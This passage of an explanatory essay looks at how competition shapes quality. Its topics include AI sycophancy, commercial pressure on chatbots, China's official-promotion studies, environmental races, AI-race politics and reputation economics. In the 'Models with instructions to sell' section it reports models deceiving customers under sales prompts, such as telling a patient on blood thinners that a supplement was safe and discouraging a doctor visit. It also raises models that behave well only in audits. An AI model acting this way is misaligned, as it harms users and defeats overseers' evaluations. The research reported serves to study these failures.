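El and Zou describe their results as a race to the bottom, but their experiment always has two competing messages and never varies the strength of competition. A monopolist could train a model on the same choices to sell more or hold people's attention longer, with similar effects. The experiment is good evidence that optimising for an audience's approval can increase deception, but it can't show whether more competition would make this worse.

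### Models with instructions to sell

A business can also push a model towards deception without training it, by giving it instructions that users don't see. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested eight leading models of the time as sales assistants and advisers in health care, finance, law, travel and shopping, in scenarios where the most profitable products were also the most likely to harm the customer. One AI model played the customer, and another scored the conversations from 1 (the assistant protected the customer) to 10 (it fully followed the harmful instructions).

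Petrova and Burden ran 32 scenarios at five levels of commercial pressure. The mildest commercial instruction was to help customers find suitable products. The most extreme said that revenue was the only metric and told the model to leave out any warning that might make a customer hesitate. At that level, the share of conversations scoring 7 or more, which meant that the model had actively harmed or deceived the customer, was:

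| Model | Serious failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% |

In one conversation, Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. None of the models became significantly more careful when the possible harm was more serious, and five did worse.

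Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, which might have helped its score, but Petrova and Burden checked its judgements against those of other models and people and found almost no bias. The scenarios were simulated, and developers have since replaced several of these models. Commercial instructions weren't the only cause of failure. With no sales target, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan an elaborate deception to hide a trip to Syria from their parents.

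The instructions represent a business's wish to sell more, so the study shows what a business under pressure could get a model to do, but not how often businesses try. It also doesn't test whether developers lose customers when their models refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the best results, are among the most successful in the industry, so a developer can succeed even if its models refuse harmful sales instructions.

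### How rivalry between biased models could help users

Competition may also limit how much a model's bias affects users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user who can choose between several differently biased models may do as well as they would with a perfectly aligned one.

Suppose two drug companies each offer an AI model that advises doctors. A doctor cares only about the benefit to the patient, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each company also values that benefit, but adds 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. For one patient, the values might be:

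| Choice | Benefit to the patient | Value to company A | Value to company B | Average of the companies' values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Drug B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Company A would rather sell the worse drug, but the average of the two companies' values is always the patient's benefit plus 0.15. The same amount is added to both drugs, so it doesn't affect which is better. The set of all weighted averages of the companies' goals is their convex hull, and the theorem requires the user's goal to lie in or near it, apart from a constant. In symbols, there must be weights w that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every choice and situation

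|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

where U₁, U₂ and so on are the providers' values, u is the user's value and ε is the largest error. In this example, ε is 0.

To see how competition helps, suppose half of the doctor's patients do better on each drug, and the doctor can't tell which patients need which drug. The right drug gives a benefit of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.5. If company A's model always recommends drug A and the doctor relies on it, the average benefit is 0.55. Company B sells nothing and gets a value of 0.55.

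If B offers an honest model, the doctor switches to it. The average benefit rises to 0.6, half the patients take drug B, and B's value rises to 0.75. B could gain even more at first by offering a model only slightly more honest than A's, but A could then offer an even more honest one, much as shops undercut each other's prices. This competition can end only when one of them offers an honest model.

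Collina and colleagues prove that whenever no provider can gain by changing only its own model, a user who picks the best model does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned one. They prove similar results for users who consult every model, under further conditions.

The guarantee weakens if the companies' biases don't cancel out. Suppose the companies share their profits, so each values either drug at 0.3 more than the patient does. The patient would do best with no drug, at 0.7. Both companies also value no drug at 0.7, but they value drug B at 0.9, so neither gains by offering a model that advises against treatment. AI developers might share a bias like this if they all gain when people come to rely on chatbots.

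Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of models can match people's preferences better than any one model. They gave an AI model 100 differently worded instructions for rating films and compared the results with people's average ratings. The best weighted average of the 100 versions' ratings had a squared error 71% lower than the best single version's. A simple average did worse than the best single version, so the weights matter. The versions differed mostly in the wording of their instructions, but real providers may share commercial interests that no weighting can remove.

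### Whether users can judge what they get

The theorem also assumes that users know how good each model is for them, which is harder to accept. If company A's model is so reassuring that the doctor overrates it by 0.06, the doctor will value its biased advice at 0.61 instead of 0.55. An honest model worth 0.60 then attracts nobody, so company B has no reason to offer one.

ChatGPT's users made a similar mistake when they preferred HH in the A/B test, if OpenAI was right to conclude later that the update was bad for them. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users draw correct conclusions from what models tell them. One version of the theorem allows for some random errors in users' actions, but not for users being swayed by flattery. The assumption is more plausible for a programmer who can run a model's code than for someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner.

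A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), extends the theorem to many users who want different things from the same model. The guarantee still holds if providers can tailor a model to each user, but it can fail if everyone gets the same model, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to stop a few users from making decisions it dislikes.

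This is an argument for personalised chatbots, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also accepts that one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. But personalisation can make flattery more effective. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. In the follow-up, flattery can't mislead anyone, because each user picks the provider that is really best for them.

### Alignment as something to compete on

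Developers might also compete to make their models better aligned, if they could measure alignment. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that this is already happening. The pressure to release new models has given developers strong reasons to build better tools for finding bad behaviour. In one such tool, Petri, an AI model draws another into realistic conversations to look for deception, sycophancy and other faults, which a third model scores. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that Petri gave the company its first alignment metric to improve on.

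According to Rinehart, scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable. In *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", which suggests the company expects alignment to attract customers.

The trend alone doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. The developers may have acted out of concern for safety or fear of lawsuits, and Rinehart doesn't compare them with developers that faced less competition. Alignment scores are also subject to Goodhart's law, since a model might learn to behave well only in audits. Rinehart accepts that progress may not continue as models become more capable, and treats xAI as an exception. xAI competes with the same companies, yet its model Grok 4.1 had the highest failure rate in Petrova and Burden's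 tests, which also used Petri.

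## Competition between governments on measured results

A tutoring company that keeps losing pupils eventually closes, but a country whose economy grows slowly usually survives. The selection that Alchian described among firms is therefore much weaker among states. War can be an exception, as it was for the Māori tribes that failed to get guns. More often, a government that falls behind its neighbours loses investment, influence or the next election.

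A government can also order all the companies in a market to make the same correction. But the government may face the same problem itself if it fears that strict rules will drive companies abroad. Officials inside a government compete too, usually for promotion, and their superiors may judge them by numbers.

### Growth and promotion in China

Researchers have studied this kind of contest most in China. Higher levels of the Communist Party decide which local leaders to promote, and the government publishes economic growth rates for every province, city and county. Many economists came to see the system as a tournament in which officials won promotion by delivering growth. Such a tournament would give officials a reason to neglect other goods, such as clean rivers.

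The best-known evidence comes from *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which studied the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. It found that leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

This finding has not held up well. *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao, 2024) reports that a team that included Tao could not reproduce it after fixing errors in the data. The paper also lists 13 studies that tested whether economic performance helped officials' careers. Three found a clear benefit, four found none, and six had mixed results, such as a benefit only for older leaders or only in one period. *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (Wiebe, 2021) found no correlation between growth and promotion among leaders of prefectures, the level below provinces.

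Su and Tao also ran their own test on provincial party secretaries and governors from 1978 to 2020. They compared each leader's chances of promotion at different points in their career, so that lasting qualities such as ambition couldn't distort the result. Having worked with the country's top leader improved those chances, but faster growth did not. The method is better at detecting rewards for a few good years than for lasting ability, so the finding doesn't rule out every version of the tournament.

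The party's rules don't much resemble a tournament either. Work achievements are only one of five things assessors consider, and an official needs favourable votes from at least two-thirds of colleagues and subordinates to be a candidate for promotion. In one annual assessment in Gansu province, assessors judged only 1% of 2,038 leading officials unfit for their posts or for higher ones. The evidence that growth helped officials get promoted is weak, though they may still have pursued it because they believed it would help.

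### Targets that officials could be punished for missing

Su and Tao think the assessments serve mainly to punish poor performers. If so, officials should respond most to targets that carry a penalty, and two studies suggest they do.

In 2004, China began setting each province ceilings on deaths from various kinds of accident. Exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. Provinces often reported totals just below the ceiling and rarely reported totals just above it. By chance alone, a province with a ceiling of 100 would be about as likely to report 98 deaths as 102.

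The pattern suggests that some officials altered the records. An official nearing the limit might have closed a dangerous mine, but few could control deaths this precisely. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials incentives to improve safety. Those cities may have become safer, or more people may have had a reason to hide deaths.

The second study, *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2013), used readings from 499 river stations between 2004 and 2010. Falsified records are less of a concern here because the central government ran the stations. Provinces had tended to put polluting factories near their downstream borders, where the river carried most of the harm out of the province. In 2005, chemical oxygen demand (COD), a common measure of industrial pollution, averaged 10.5 milligrams per litre at stations on provincial borders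 and 7.0 elsewhere.

That year the central government set a binding target for cutting COD, and it later announced that the pollution targets would outweigh all of an official's other achievements. By 2010, COD had fallen by about 4 milligrams per litre more at the border stations than at the others, closing most of the gap. It fell faster where the leaders on both sides of a border were 60 or younger and so had more of their careers ahead of them. The pulp and paper industry produced about a third of industrial COD, and its new mills also opened further from the border stations than before.

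Kahn and colleagues ran the same comparison on seven measures that had no target, including lead, mercury and petroleum, some of them more harmful to health than COD. They found no extra improvement at the borders. They counted a rise in dissolved oxygen there as a worsening, although more oxygen normally means cleaner water. The final version, *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (2015), also reports progress on the targeted measures and contrasts them with heavy metals, which had no target.

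In this study, average COD across all stations fell by 45% between 2004 and 2010, while petroleum fell by about 65%. The untargeted pollutants also fell, but no faster at the borders than elsewhere. Officials seem to have made a special effort on COD without letting the other pollutants get worse, although people often cite the study as evidence that they cut the pollution they were judged on and neglected the rest.

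Even a government that sets the same rules for every province has to choose what to measure. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes another study of China's water rules, with less favourable results. Local officials enforced the rules more strictly on firms that the central government tracked. Those firms became significantly less productive, while firms it didn't track continued to pollute.

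### Whether governments race to weaken their rules

If factories can move, a state with weak pollution rules might attract them from a state with strict ones, and each state might then weaken its rules to compete. The United States is a good place to look for this race to the bottom because its states compete for the same employers and do much of the enforcement of federal environmental law.

David Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) examined how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous-waste rules from 1985 to 2000. Konisky found that states responded to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment. He did not find the pattern expected in a race to the bottom, where states relax enforcement when a rival is laxer but ignore stricter rivals.

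Katharina Holzinger, Christoph Knill and Thomas Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, compared 40 environmental policies in 24 countries from 1970 to 2000. The countries' policies grew more alike, mostly by becoming stricter. International agreements and exchanges of ideas between governments explained much of the change, and competition for business explained little.

Trade can even push standards up. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers did not want to give up a market that large, so they built cleaner cars. Once they had paid to develop these cars, they had less to lose if other places adopted the same limits, and several did.

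Vogel's mechanism needs a large market and a rule about the product itself. A country can refuse to admit a dirty car, but it can't tell from a sheet of steel how much smoke the steelworks produced. Some AI rules are like limits on car exhaust, because a company that wants European customers has to follow European rules on what its chatbot may do to them. Rules on how carefully a company tests a model it uses only for its own research are more like rules for steelworks, so a strict country has less power to spread them.

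The reassuring findings about pollution may also depend on who suffers from it. Voters breathe their own state's air and can punish a governor who lets it get worse. Governments control pollution less well when the harm crosses a border. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate by Hilary Sigman that water quality was 4% lower downstream of US states that had taken over enforcement of federal water rules. If a careless AI developer could cause harm worldwide, its home country would bear only part of that harm while keeping most of the tax revenue and military benefit. The harms from AI could therefore be more like river pollution than local smog, so the lack of a general race to the bottom in environmental law is only limited reassurance about AI.

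### Rivals as a reason to ease AI rules

American officials have often cited China when arguing for lighter AI rules, and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives many examples. Soon after taking office in 2025, President Trump rescinded an order that required AI companies to report basic safety information. The White House later published an AI plan called "Winning the Race", which promised to cut red tape. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans dependent on Chinese AI, and Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style rules.

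Industry groups used the same argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on judges, the conditions attached to federal funding, and Congress.

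In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It presented the change as part of a programme to make European companies more competitive, after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. But the Commission also argued that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed in order to comply, which would have been a problem even if Europe had no rivals.

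A politician who cites a rival may have other motives. Companies that dislike a rule have an incentive to mention China, and some of the changes are hard to explain by competition. For example, the White House plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety frameworks, which would do little to help an American company build a better model than a Chinese one. These cases show that competition is a popular argument for weaker rules, but not how many of the rules would have survived without it.

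### Is there a race to win?

Arbel and Tokson think the argument is wrong as well as overused. They see no finish line in AI like the one in the race to the Moon. A lead also doesn't last long, because rivals copy what works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this, using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

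Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in some technologies, including stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. They argue that those leads rest on factories and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than software. They also consider whether AI could improve itself so quickly that no one can ever catch the leader, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. This last argument is the weakest part of their case, because it depends on a forecast about something with no close precedent.

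If copying is easy, winning is worth less and a country that slows down has less to fear, since it can soon learn from whoever goes ahead. But copying also keeps leads short, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a small lead can't be very cautious without being overtaken. Which effect matters more depends on whether governments believe a lead of a few months is worth having.

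Governments that believe they are in an AI race may bring about the race they fear, because each sees its rival's spending as a threat and spends more in response. Arbel and Tokson want the United States to pursue AI that is safe and reliable as well as capable, which they think would leave room for agreements with China on safety standards and military uses.

Britain has proposed an agreement of this general kind. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to broker a global deal on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November, he called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The proposed "Manchester Compact" would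 call for incident reports, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in what AI systems do (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. This makes an agreement between governments more valuable but harder to write, because they can't simply require a method known to work. They would also need a way to tell whether the others were complying. Independent checks could help, if countries let outsiders see their most advanced systems.

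Britain seems inclined to wait for other countries. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. AI developers have likewise made promises that depend on what their rivals do.

### Speed in war

Military competition gives governments the strongest reason to value speed. Arbel and Tokson quote an order in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for bringing AI into a range of military systems and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commanders can count the targets they strike in a day, but they may take weeks to learn whether each target was what they thought it was.

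The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how fast this work can be done with AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, but we can't tell from this how long anyone spent checking each target, since many people can work at once and may have started before the war.

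One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is still disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

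Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. If the intelligence was out of date, a slower process might have caught the mistake, or people might have made the same one without AI. The Pentagon's findings could help settle that, but they may not show whether fear of a rival was the reason for the pace. The race American officials describe is with China, not with Iran, the enemy in this war.

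## Reputation, ratings and reviews as a check on hidden quality

Parents who can't see whether a tutoring company keeps children curious may still find out later, from their own child or from other parents. If enough of them then leave, the company has a reason to protect curiosity even though no metric covers it. That reason is stronger when the company would lose more profit and when parents are more likely to find out.

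Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what can happen without such a threat. Owners of used cars know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average. Suppose owners value their cars at anything from £0 to £2,000, with every value equally common, and any given car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of £1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than £1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth £500 on average to their owners and £750 to buyers, so nobody will pay £1,000. The same problem arises at every other price, so no cars change hands, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

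When buyers can't judge the quality of used cars, a seller who brings a good one to market mainly raises the average quality, which benefits all the other sellers. Akerlof listed several institutions that help buyers tell sellers apart, including guarantees, licences, brand names and chains. American restaurant chains, for example, appeared mostly on highways between cities, where travellers didn't know the local restaurants.

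A guarantee may cover only the first year of a washing machine that should last ten. A brand name can give the maker a reason to build it to last, because disappointed customers know which company to avoid.

### When a reputation is worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. They assumed that courts don't enforce promises about quality, that managers place no value on honesty, and that customers tell each other everything. A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses all of them in the next period. Even so, firms in a perfectly competitive market would cheat, because the price just covers their costs and they have no future profit to lose.

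Suppose a firm makes a profit of π in each period and could save *c* by cutting quality. Customers have a chance *d* of finding out, in which case they all leave for good. The firm values a pound of next period's profit at δ pounds today. Its future profit is then worth

πδ + πδ² + πδ³ + … = πδ/(1 − δ)

If the firm cuts quality for one period, it gains *c* for certain and loses this future profit with probability *d*. It therefore keeps quality up if

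c ≤ πδd/(1 − δ)

The same condition applies to a firm that plans to keep cutting quality until customers notice, because it faces the same choice in every period.

If π is £10 and δ is 0.9, the future profit is worth £90. When customers always find out about a cut in quality, as Klein and Leffler assumed, the firm will turn down any saving of up to £90 from making one. If customers have a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the limit falls to £9, and if the chance is one in a hundred, it falls to 90p.

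The condition also gives the profit a company needs to stay honest. Suppose a tutoring company could save £4 a lesson by no longer training its teachers to make children curious. To make the training worth keeping, it needs a profit of 44p a lesson if parents would always find out, and £4.44 if they have a one-in-ten chance of finding out. If the chance is one in a hundred, it needs £44, and few parents would pay that much extra for something they can't see.

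Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains how this extra profit can survive when new firms are free to enter. A newcomer has no reputation, so it must at first sell good products at the price of poor ones. Its later profits repay that early loss. A high price for a trusted brand therefore doesn't prove that the firm faces too little competition.

According to the working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), the necessary premium is larger when people buy rarely, when problems take a long time to appear, when customers are slow to change their minds about a firm, and when a quality is hard to detect even after purchase, as with a product's safety features.

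### What customers can find out

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. People can inspect clothes before they pay, but they have to drink a wine to know whether they like it. Car repairs and medical treatment are often credence goods, which buyers can't judge even after using them. A driver whose car runs well again may never learn whether it needed the new part.

Many products combine qualities that buyers can check before purchase, qualities they discover through use, and qualities they may never be able to judge. Parents can compare tutoring fees before they sign up, and they soon learn whether their child finds the lessons boring, but they may never know how much the lessons affected the child's curiosity at 18. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery in the April 2025 update, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, but users have no similar way to see how well OpenAI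 protects its models from theft.

Laboratory markets suggest that reputation works much better when buyers can judge a product after using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes an experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which buyers could do this. Sellers offered better quality when buyers could recognise them from earlier rounds, and results improved further when buyers could also choose between sellers, so competition raised a quality that buyers couldn't see when they paid.

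Dulleck and colleagues then tested credence goods with 936 participants. Each buyer needed either a major or a minor treatment, but only the seller knew which. The table shows how often buyers who needed the major treatment got the minor one:

| Market | Buyers can't check which treatment they got | Buyers can check |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous seller | 53% | 60% |
| One seller, whom buyers can recognise | 56% | 38% |
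| Several anonymous sellers | 73% | 53% |
| Several sellers, whom buyers can recognise | 64% | 36% |

None of the differences in the first column is statistically significant. In the second column, cheating was significantly less common with several recognisable sellers than with one anonymous seller. Reputation and competition together therefore reduced cheating once buyers had a little more information, though sellers still cheated more than a third of the buyers who needed the major treatment.

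A rule requiring sellers to provide a sufficient treatment did far more. When buyers faced one anonymous seller and couldn't check the treatment, the rule raised the share of the possible gains from trade that people achieved from 18% to 84%. The experiment may understate how well reputation works in real markets, because buyers could remember only their own dealings with a seller and couldn't warn each other.

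### How competition affects the threat

Competition weakens reputation as a check on hidden quality if it reduces the profit a firm would lose by cheating. In *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, Kranton (2003) shows how this can happen even when customers learn about all past cheating.

Suppose every tutoring company charges enough to make honesty worthwhile, and one of them lowers its fee for a term. Parents needn't expect worse lessons, because the profit from later terms still gives the company a reason to stay honest. If the new families tend to stay, the price cut pays for itself, and every rival has the same reason to make one. The premium that protected quality can then disappear. If the new families would soon leave, the company would do better to cheat them. Parents who understand this will stay away, so the price cut fails and the premium survives.

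Competition can also strengthen the check, because customers who catch a monopolist cheating may have no other seller to switch to. *Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) models both effects with one firm that chooses between high and low quality and rivals that always produce high quality. The outcome can be worst with no rivals or with very many.

For example, suppose that the rivals' products are perfect substitutes, that a high-quality unit costs 0.1 when the most anyone would pay is 1, and that δ is 0.9. The quality index is 0.89 for low quality and 1 for high quality. Bar-Isaac's formulas then imply that the firm cheats if it has no rivals, keeps quality up with 1 to 17 rivals, and cheats again with 18 or more. The numbers are invented, and different ones could remove the middle range. But the example shows why finding that some competition helps doesn't imply that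 more would help.

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely companies are to repay their debts. The companies pay for the grades and want them to be high, while investors want accurate ones. Defaults are rare and may come years later, so an agency can be too generous for a long time before investors notice.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the rise of a third rating agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Where Fitch grew more, the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at explaining bond prices and predicting default. In one estimate, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three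 years as those it rated "investment grade", the safer category. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely to default.

Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that defaults there were not harder to predict to begin with. They think the older agencies may have had less future profit to protect, as the reputation condition implies, but they also consider whether companies were shopping around for the best rating.

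Later studies have produced conflicting results. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) accounted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. A multi-country study described by HKUST (2023) linked greater market power with stricter ratings. When a Japanese agency gained official recognition in the United States, S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings elsewhere. On balance, the evidence suggests that competition made ratings more generous, but Bae and colleagues' result is a good reason not to rely on the Fitch case alone.

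### What star ratings measure

Online reviews could strengthen reputation by letting one customer warn thousands of others, and they clearly affect where people spend their money. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, Luca (2011) used the fact that Yelp rounded restaurants' average ratings to the nearest half star. A restaurant averaging 3.24 would show three stars and one averaging 3.26 would show three and a half, although diners had rated them almost equally. By comparing restaurants on either side of such thresholds, Luca estimated that an extra star raises revenue by 5% to 9%.

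Positive Yelp reviews increased business only for independent restaurants. Diners already knew what to expect from a chain, as Akerlof's account of highway restaurants would suggest. Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011) notes that the data covered all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, and that chains lost market share. Yelp may have partly replaced brand names as a guide to quality.

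Buyers of many products can't judge the qualities that matter most, even after using them. *Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared Amazon users' ratings of 1,272 products with scores from Consumer Reports, which tests products in laboratories. When two products in the same category had different user ratings, the higher-rated one also had the better test score only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Users also rated expensive products and premium brands higher than their test scores justified.

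Some of this disagreement is harmless, because laboratory tests can miss things that owners care about, such as whether a pushchair is pleasant to use. The disagreement matters more for a child's car seat, because parents know whether the straps are easy to fasten, but very few ever learn how well the seat protects a child in a crash.

Ratings can also lose their meaning over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied an online marketplace where employers rate freelance workers. Public ratings rose for years, but the ratings employers gave in private did not rise to match. Employers didn't want to damage a worker's prospects, and as high ratings became normal, anything less than a perfect score did more damage. When the marketplace began publishing averages of the private ratings, those soon started to rise too.

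### Nursing homes on Yelp

A rating can bring a provider more customers without leading it to improve. *Does Social Media Dominate Government Report Cards in Influencing Nursing Home Demand?* (Li, Lu and Lu, 2023) compared Yelp's ratings of American nursing homes with the government's. Homes with better Yelp ratings attracted more residents. Yelp ratings had a stronger effect than government ratings, mainly where many people used Yelp or where consumers had less education. McKnight's, a trade publication, reports that an extra Yelp star raised admissions paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, by 2.6% more than an extra government star did.

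Homes with higher Yelp ratings also earned more. Yet Li and colleagues found little evidence that homes improved their care in response to their ratings. This is a problem for the idea that reviews push providers to improve, because the homes had a financial reason to do so.

One possible reason is that managers didn't know how to earn better reviews. Most of the effect came from one-star and five-star ratings, which may depend on a single terrible or wonderful experience. Families can see whether the staff are friendly and the rooms are clean, but can't easily tell whether a nurse gives the right medicine at night. A home could respond by improving what visitors notice, which researchers who measure clinical care might not detect.

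### Bought and machine-written reviews

Sellers can also raise their ratings by posting fake reviews. *Fake It till you make it* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied suspicious restaurant reviews on Yelp. Restaurants were more likely to fake reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which gain less from Yelp, did so less often. Restaurants that faced more competition were more likely to receive negative fake reviews, which suggests that some came from rivals.

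He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, monitored Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited people to write favourable reviews. The reviewers usually bought the product and the seller then refunded them. Ratings and sales rose while a seller was buying reviews. After the seller stopped, average ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, especially for new products. Good products that only needed help attracting their first customers wouldn't follow this pattern, so the researchers concluded that the sellers who bought reviews were mostly selling poor products.

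AI makes convincing reviews much cheaper to write. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and AI models did no better. People tended to be too suspicious of positive reviews and were particularly bad at recognising fake negative ones, so AI may be most useful to a seller who wants to damage a rival.

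Meng and colleagues recommend that review sites verify that reviewers bought the product. This would stop someone from posting thousands of reviews at almost no cost. It wouldn't stop the sellers in the Facebook groups, because their reviewers did buy the product. Those sellers' main expense is the refund, which AI doesn't reduce, so verification protects expensive products better than cheap ones.

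In the reputation condition, fake reviews reduce *d* by making real complaints harder to find. They also make an honest firm's good reputation less valuable, since customers can't distinguish it from a bought one.

### Staff who speak out about AI developers

A user can tell whether the code an AI model writes runs, but not whether staff read the warnings from the developer's monitoring software, or whether managers would delay a launch over a safety concern. Employees can see these things. They can also punish a company they distrust, because AI developers compete hard for skilled staff.

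Several people used that position in the autumn of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

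People who resign usually give up a good salary, which is some evidence that they are sincere but not that they are right, and colleagues who looked at the same facts and stayed rarely make the news. A resignation also gives customers little help in choosing another company. Coxon criticised both leading companies, so a customer who believed all the criticism would have no reason to switch from one to the other, and neither company would lose profit to its rival.

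A company may still find it harder to recruit. But on 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers. If many did, the loss would hurt the companies at first, but they would then have fewer employees who notice problems and are willing to report them.

Employees can also lose their jobs over what they tell outsiders. The Associated Press reported in October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. The three dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR, an outside evaluator, was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way other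 employees may become more cautious, and the three said they feared this had already happened.

### Outside reviewers and safety scorecards

Independent reviewers can compare companies, which a single employee can rarely do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts grades developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

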